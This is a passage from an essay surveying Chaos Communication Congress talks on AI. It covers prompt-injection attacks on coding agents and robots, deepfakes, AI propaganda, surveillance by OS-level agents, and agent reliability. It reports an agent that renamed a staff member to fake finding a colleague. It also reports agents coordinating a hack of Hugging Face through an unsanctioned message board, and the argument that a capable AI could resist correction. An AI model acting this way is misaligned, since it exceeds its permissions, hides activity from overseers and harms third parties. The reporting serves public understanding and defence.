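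Rehberger also criticised the industry for getting used to agents that can run any command on a developer's machine. In the same month, the programmer Willison (2025) similarly warned on his weblog that organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Rehberger advised companies to assume that an attacker can take over any agent, and to isolate agents from the rest of the computer, turn off automatic approval and keep passwords and keys out of reach.

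Willison (2026) listed much the same precautions in an August entry about an attack on Claude Code. A reader pointed out that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website but was misled by its surroundings. Agents would therefore not be safe even if instructions could be perfectly separated from data.

Other speakers at 39C3 discussed prompt injection. Mike Perry presented a tool that uses LLMs to find attacks on other LLMs. He had used it to become one of the winners of an OpenAI contest. According to the CCC's schedule, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao combined prompt injection with conventional security flaws to take control of humanoid robots.

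Jarmul wanted to help people resist the companies and authorities that watch them. Rehberger mostly treats LLMs as a security tester would treat any other software, looking for security holes, reporting them and checking whether the maker has fixed them.

### The chancellor who banned a party

On the first day of 37C3, Philipp Ruch and Stefan Pelzer of the Centre for Political Beauty, a German group of activist artists, spoke about a deepfake they had made a month earlier. Their talk's title translates roughly as "Scholz cracks down: the AfD gets banned – and so do deepfakes!" The AfD is Germany's main far-right party, and Olaf Scholz was chancellor at the time.

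The group had taken footage of a real 2022 address by Scholz and replaced the sound with an AI-generated speech, according to the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. The video opened with an imitation of the chancellery's logo. In it, Scholz appeared to announce that the government would ask the Federal Constitutional Court to ban the AfD, and to invite the public to send in evidence against the party. The AI news site The Decoder reported that the website for this evidence was real and belonged to the group.

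The government considered legal action and later went to court. The group defended the video as satire and a work of art. It took the first version down and uploaded it again with a note saying who had made it, and in mid-December it said that YouTube had made the original available again. Verfassungsblog's *Wie viel Unwahrheit verträgt die Kunst?* (2023) described these events and argued that a ban on distributing the video would probably be a proportionate limit on artistic freedom.

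A Berlin court ruled against the group in early 2024, after the talk. The court found that viewers could still take the second version for an official address, even though it contained the words "Politische Schönheit Originals", background music and lips that didn't match the speech. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges stressed that people remain free to criticise political parties, but objected that fake news of this kind could undermine trust in what the government tells the public and in news reporting generally.

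The group could reply that satire often imitates its target closely and that a clear label at the start spoils the joke. But the video asked viewers to send evidence, and anyone who did so because they thought the request came from the chancellor wasn't in on the joke. A survey of viewers would have been a better way to find out how many people believed the video than either side's reading of the logo and the lips. In *Der falsche Scholzomat*, published in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, Reinhardt (2023) dismissed the whole action as self-promotion.

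### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Katharina Nocun, a German author and civil-liberties activist, spoke at 39C3 about how authoritarian politicians and their supporters use AI-generated content. Her examples in the CCC's programme include a video of President Trump dropping excrement on protesters from a fighter jet, and AfD supporters' pictures of an idyllic world full of blond children and women in dirndls. She asked whether these were just bad taste or something more.

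Hardly anyone can have believed the jet video was real, and a picture of an invented happy family contains no claim that a fact-checker could refute. Such images can stir contempt or longing even in people who know how they were made, so a "made with AI" label may do little to weaken their effect.

Other images come closer to forged evidence. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) describes AI pictures of scenes for which no real photographs may exist, such as crimes by migrants. In a sample of 883 posts, the researchers also found 102 AI-generated far-right music videos and three female influencers who don't exist. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025) looked at the TikTok account of the AfD politician Maximilian Krah before the 2024 European elections. Twenty-eight of his videos had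 AI-generated cover images, and together they reached over 1.3 million views.

These figures support Nocun's view that the far right is serious about using the technology. The AfD also posts far more synthetic images than other German parties do, often without a clear label. According to CORRECTIV's *Die Propaganda-KI der AfD*, a company belonging to the party's national executive has built a tool that produces finished posts, slogans and graphics at the push of a button, using technology from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But view counts don't show whether viewers mistook the images for photographs or changed their votes because of them. To find that out, researchers would have to show some people the AI images and others ordinary party material, then compare their opinions.

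### Invented books in Wikipedia

In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, Mathias Schindler described writing a tool, with help from the LLM Claude, to find and correct mistyped ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The tool found typing errors, but it also led him by accident to articles that people had written with ChatGPT and similar programs.

The last digit of an ISBN is a check on the others. In the current 13-digit version, multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results must give a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7, the first twelve digits give 93, so the last must be 7. An LLM that invents a source can easily produce a number that looks like an ISBN but fails this test.

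The test is simple and, unlike many detectors of AI text, doesn't rely on guesses about writing style. It still misses some invented ISBNs. If their last digit is effectively random, one in ten will pass, though three in the same article would all pass only one time in a thousand. It also raises false alarms, because some publishers miscalculate the digit and print a wrong ISBN in a real book. And it can't flag an article that cites no books. Schindler's finds therefore don't show how much of Wikipedia comes from LLMs. He wrote that the models fail at these checksums "for now", and a model that looks up its sources would copy valid numbers even if the text around them was wrong.

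Schindler then contacted the people who had uploaded the texts. Many had wanted to help Wikipedia and hadn't understood that an LLM can invent its sources, so they were the first to be fooled. The uploaders as a group may be less innocent than the ones he spoke to, since anyone who had planted false articles on purpose would have had little reason to talk to him.

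## Why did speakers treat AI as a question of surveillance and power?

Most of the speakers discussed so far showed how one kind of system goes wrong or how to fool it. A few others tried to explain why companies build such systems, mostly by looking at who owns the technology and how it earns money. Some of them had little patience with the fear that AI itself might escape human control.

### Corporations as slow AI

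In *Dude you broke the Future*, the opening speech of 34C3, Stross said that artificial intelligence had already existed for centuries in the form of corporations, which he called "very old, very slow" AIs. A corporation is a legal person that pursues goals, and it can survive the replacement of its workers one by one, much as a body replaces its cells.

Stross was criticising Elon Musk's fear of the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it ends up turning all the metal in the solar system into paperclips. Stross said several companies Musk owned were already machines of this sort. Whatever a company officially makes, it also has to bring in revenue, or it goes bust or a bigger company buys it. It usually earns the money by selling its product, but sometimes it changes its surroundings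 instead, as when carmakers lobby for laws that favour cars over trams. Boing Boing (2017) names the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang as another supporter of this view, and adds that technology billionaires fear the businesses they only nominally command and project that fear onto computers.

The analogy is most useful for explaining surveillance, which in Stross's account can arise without anyone wanting to spy. He traced today's web to a decision around 1995 to fund it with advertising. Advertisers compete for attention, and each person has only 168 hours of it a week. To get more of those hours, companies have to learn what each person reacts to and show them more of it, including things that frighten or enrage them.

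Stross was pessimistic about regulation. Regulators need staff who understand an industry, and most people who do have worked in it. The head of the US telecoms regulator had been a lawyer for Verizon, one of the companies he now oversaw. Regulators are also slow. That month the European Court of Justice had ruled that Uber was a taxi service, eight years after the company was founded. The watchdogs that Markus Beckedahl wanted for automated decisions would face both problems, and Stross admitted he had no answer to either.

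Stross's own examples show that the analogy has limits. He said that cars are far safer than they were in the 1930s because governments forced manufacturers to change them, and that corporations have several goals at once, including whatever the current boss wants. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Dude you broke the future* (2018) objected that companies adapt to the society around them, while the paperclip maximiser is meant to be something that doesn't. When a listener at the Congress asked whether he meant the comparison literally, Stross said "almost literally", arguing that it makes no difference whether software or people in a box follow the rules. But people in a company usually understand what they are doing, and some refuse to do it or tell a journalist.

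The analogy also doesn't refute Musk's fear. If governments can barely restrain a slow AI made of people, they would probably have more trouble with a fast one made of software, as Stross himself said. He saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon, and compared the AI of the time to a Boeing 737, which flies but is nothing like a seagull. But the danger in the paperclip story comes from a capable machine with the wrong goal, even if it isn't human-like.

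### What deep learning costs

At 36C3, Nadja Geisler and Benjamin Hättasch of TU Darmstadt raised different doubts about deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. In the subtitle of their talk, they asked how long things could go on like this. In the abstract, reproduced in Calendify's *Der Deep Learning Hype*, they first wrote that competition and the pressure to publish lead researchers to neglect evaluation and produce results that others can't reproduce. They added that impressive descriptions don't always accompany the best results, and that useful ideas from outside deep learning get ignored because so many people work on the same thing.

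Their social criticism is closer to that of other speakers at the Congress. Machines can discriminate, influence people's decisions and lull them into a false sense of security, and people give machines tasks they can't handle. The two speakers gave an interview to the radio station Deutschlandfunk after the talk, according to TU Darmstadt's *36th Chaos Communication Congress* (2020).

Seven years later, what neural networks can and can't do has changed greatly, and anyone who expected deep learning to stall soon after 2019 was wrong. That success doesn't refute the complaint about research habits, because a field can build powerful systems and still publish results that nobody can repeat. The complaint about neglected alternatives is hard to test because nobody did the research that would provide results to compare.

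The third part of the talk was about electricity, materials and carbon emissions. *Nachhaltigkeit von KI*, by Züger, Faßbender and colleagues, distinguishes between using AI for sustainability and making AI itself sustainable, and Geisler and Hättasch asked about both. A widely quoted estimate from 2019, the year of their talk, appears in UC San Diego's *Carbon footprint comparison* and puts the emissions from developing a language model with "neural architecture search" at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO₂. This method tries out many versions of a network to find a good design, so the figure overstates the emissions from training one model once.

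By 2026 the debate had moved from single models to whole data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and it expects strong growth up to 2030, with AI as a main cause. If each kilowatt-hour produces 0.4 kilograms of CO₂, which is a rough assumption, the 2025 figure comes to 194 million tonnes, or about 680,000 times the estimate for that one search. Much of this electricity has nothing to do with AI, so the comparison is a better guide to the scale of data centre emissions than to AI's responsibility for them.

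In *What is this?* at 37C3, etrommer asked how bad the energy use of these models "really" is and presented ways to shrink them so that recent language models run on ordinary graphics cards. Better engineering can help only up to a point. If the energy per answer falls by 90% but people ask for twenty times as many answers, total consumption doubles.

### Steering people by prediction

Rainer Mühlhoff's 37C3 talk "KI – Macht – Ungleichheit" was in the track on sustainability and climate justice, but he asked about the social side of sustainability. The questions he lists for the talk in *Chaos Communication Congress 37c3* include what AI has to do with cybernetics, what "control power" is, and why AI is harmful to social cohesion.

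Cybernetics is the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating up or down. An online service can similarly measure what its users click, compare that with what the company wants and change what the users see next. In these terms, control power would be the ability to steer people by adjusting their surroundings instead of giving them orders, as when an operator rearranges users' options after each choice they make.

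Several of the papers that Mühlhoff lists with the talk are about "predictive privacy" and collective data protection. A hypothetical example shows why individual consent may not be enough. Of an app's million users, 10,000 say whether they smoke. The company trains a model to predict smoking from their other data, then uses it to guess who smokes among the remaining 990,000. It can do this even though each of the 10,000 revealed only their own habits and the other users revealed nothing about smoking.

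Insurance shows how such guesses can produce inequality. Suppose 100 people each pay 100 euros, and the insurer can't tell who will need the money. A model then predicts costs of 550 euros each for ten people and 50 euros each for the other 90. If each person pays their predicted cost, the insurer takes in the same 10,000 euros and most customers are better off, but the ten may no longer be able to afford insurance.

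Insurers sorted people by age and occupation long before machine learning. As with the scores for Austrian jobseekers, the same forecast could also direct extra help to the ten. The damage therefore depends on what the model's owner is allowed to do with it, which fits the reference to power in the talk's title. Whether AI harms social cohesion overall is a broader claim. Mühlhoff assumes this harm in his question, but establishing it would require measuring trust or solidarity over time.

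### An agent that has to see everything

Meredith Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari gave the most detailed argument about surveillance on the third evening of 39C3. Whittaker is president of the encrypted messenger Signal, and Tiwari is its vice-president for strategy and global affairs. According to the transcript in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, they called the integration of AI agents into operating systems a "velvet glove coup", meaning a takeover that looks orderly.

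Whittaker argued that an AI agent can act for someone only if it knows that person's situation, which the industry calls "context". In her example, an agent booking a weekend trip from Paris to Berlin needs the calendar to find a free weekend, the bank or card details to pay and the airline account to reserve a seat, and it may look through messages and emails for the rest of what it needs. After each action, it reads the screen or other programs again to decide what to do next. Whittaker added that the most capable models are too large for a laptop or phone, so the data often has to go to a company's servers.

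She also saw a conflict between agents and consent. An agent that asks permission at every step defeats the purpose of having one, but a user who approves the whole trip approves hundreds of actions without seeing them. Whittaker compared this to letting five men in to fix the plumbing, on condition that they keep a copy of the keys and may let in anyone else they like.

Whittaker accepted that users can limit what an agent sees, but argued that each limit makes the agent less capable, while companies are advertising a butler who can do everything. A user could, for example, give a travel-booking agent the calendar and a card with a low limit, but no messages. Defenders of agents could compare them to human assistants, who are useful because they get their employer's calendar and credit card, and whose access the employer can also limit.

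Signal is particularly worried about encryption. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so neither Signal nor anyone tapping the network can read it. But the recipient's device has to turn the message back into ordinary text to display it, and a program that reads the screen gets that text without breaking any encryption. Tiwari and Whittaker call the missing separation between the operating system and the app a "blood-brain barrier". The app's developers can't restore this barrier alone, because the app runs on top of the operating system and has to rely on it.

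Tiwari's example was Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in 2024. It takes a screenshot every few seconds, and a chip in the user's own computer extracts the text and makes it searchable. Someone who remembers a friend mentioning a Korean restaurant can ask for its name and get the screenshot. This is convenient, but the database also recorded which windows the user had opened and how long they spent in each app. Tiwari described another table, still empty, that seemed designed to sort activity into topics such as medical, financial and travel.

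Security researchers protested, and Microsoft delayed Recall until 2025. In the new version, users have to turn it on themselves and unlock it with Windows Hello, which can check a face or fingerprint. Windows also keeps the database in a protected area. Tiwari said these protections make the data almost impossible to get from a switched-off, encrypted computer. He thought they do much less against malware already running when the user has logged in and allowed Recall to work.

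Such malware could often read the screen without Recall too, but it could record only what appeared after it was installed. Recall's database of old screenshots may contain last month's conversations, including messages that Signal has since deleted at the sender's request. The sender can't prevent this by leaving Recall off on their own computer, because the recipient's computer takes the screenshots.

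Signal therefore blocked Recall on Windows with a function meant to stop people from copying films, a fix Tiwari compared to putting a bandage on a bullet wound. Users who want to share their Signal window in a video call now have to turn the protection off. The protection also causes problems for blind users whose screen readers need the same access as Recall.

Whittaker suspected that companies ship features like this for money. She showed a chart in which the industry's spending far exceeded its revenue, and said that five years earlier a lead developer might have been fired for suggesting such designs. Her argument is close to Stross's point about revenue as a hidden goal, but uses a specific product as an example.

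### Three tourniquets

Whittaker called the remedies "tourniquets" because she did not think they would cure the problem. She wanted operating system makers to stop reckless deployment, and agents to stay out of every app unless its developer had explicitly let them in. She also asked for clear technical documentation and a live log in plain language, showing users, for instance, that an agent had read a budget file or sent data to a certain server. The talk's abstract also includes demands for user control over each app separately and legal protection for researchers who look for weaknesses.

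The rule about developers is the most practical of these because a bank or messaging app could protect all its users at once, without anyone having to find a hidden setting. But it would also give developers power over people who might want an agent to read their messages, for example because they can't see the screen. The user controls described in the abstract would have to resolve that conflict. A log is weaker protection, since few people will read hundreds of lines about a hotel booking, and by then the data has already been shared.

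All of this depends on a handful of companies. According to the abstract, Microsoft redesigned Recall only because of collective outrage backed by technical evidence. That is the speakers' account of Microsoft's motives, but the redesign shows that a large company can change course before a court or regulator forces it to. Stross's speech gives little reason to expect this.

### Thirty steps at 95%

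Whittaker also argued that agents don't work well enough. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a task has 30 steps, it gets all of them right with a probability of

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

or 21%. Internet Safety Labs, summarising the talk, found this number "horrifying". The result changes a lot with the success rate per step:

| Success per step | All of 30 steps right | All of 300 steps right |
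|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% |

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single one ruins the task. But an agent can notice that a command failed and try another. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.5%, and its chance of finishing 30 steps rises to 86%.

Whittaker also cited research from Carnegie Mellon University that tested agents in a simulated company. The best models failed 70% of the tasks. One agent couldn't find a colleague in the staff database, so it tried to change another person's name to the colleague's.

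Measurements on longer tasks fit Whittaker's numbers badly. She called a 95% success rate per step generous, but nine months earlier, in March 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had reported that the best models could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. The length of task that models could complete half the time had been doubling roughly every seven months. If each minute of human work counts as one step, an agent that can't repair its mistakes would need a success rate of about 98.9% per step to finish half of these 60-step tasks.

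METR mostly tests software tasks, and a 50% success rate is a low standard for anything involving a bank account. If the risk of failure is constant over time, a model succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. So part of Whittaker's objection still holds for people who need near certainty, but her 21% figure depends on a success rate she assumed, and it becomes outdated as agents improve.

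She had kept this argument separate from the rest, saying that it was the one that made investors listen, though it wasn't about privacy or security. An agent that never booked the wrong flight would still need access to the user's calendar and payment card, and Recall's screenshots of private messages would be just as useful to a thief. An agent that rarely makes accidental mistakes may still follow instructions planted by an attacker. Better agents could even make the privacy problem worse, because more people would have a reason to turn them on.

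### Salvation and catastrophe

Some speakers examined the beliefs of the people who build AI as well as their products and business models. Stross called transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human limits through technology, a "warmed-over Christian heresy" with a miracle at each difficult point in the story. There were talks on longtermism at 37C3 and on AI after capitalism at 38C3. The title of a 39C3 talk, "All Sorted by Machines of Loving Grace?", alludes to Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem about a world where machines watch over people freed from work. The 39C3 workshop against Joscha Bach's ideas was part of the same debate.

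Longtermists would not call their view a religion. They hold that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now, and that there may be a great many of them. If a trillion people could still be born, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average. Critics often object that nobody can estimate such small changes in risk, and that almost any present sacrifice seems justified if the future population is large enough.

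The case for taking catastrophic AI risk seriously doesn't depend on those numbers, because a catastrophe would also kill people who are alive today. Its supporters argue that a model's goals come out of training, so they may differ from what the developers intended. Having more resources and not being switched off help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could have reason to resist correction, even without malice or consciousness. If it succeeded, the developers might not get another chance to correct it.

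In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to METR (2026). One incident doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely, but Stross's audience in 2017 had no comparable example. Fear of superhuman AI could be justified even if it flatters the companies that build it or resembles a religion.

The two camps could agree on some of Signal's demands. Narrow permissions and a readable log would protect private messages and help a company notice when an agent does something nobody asked for. But Signal's proposals concern operating systems on people's own devices, so they would not restrict what a developer trains or runs in its own data centre, where people worried about catastrophe expect much of the danger.
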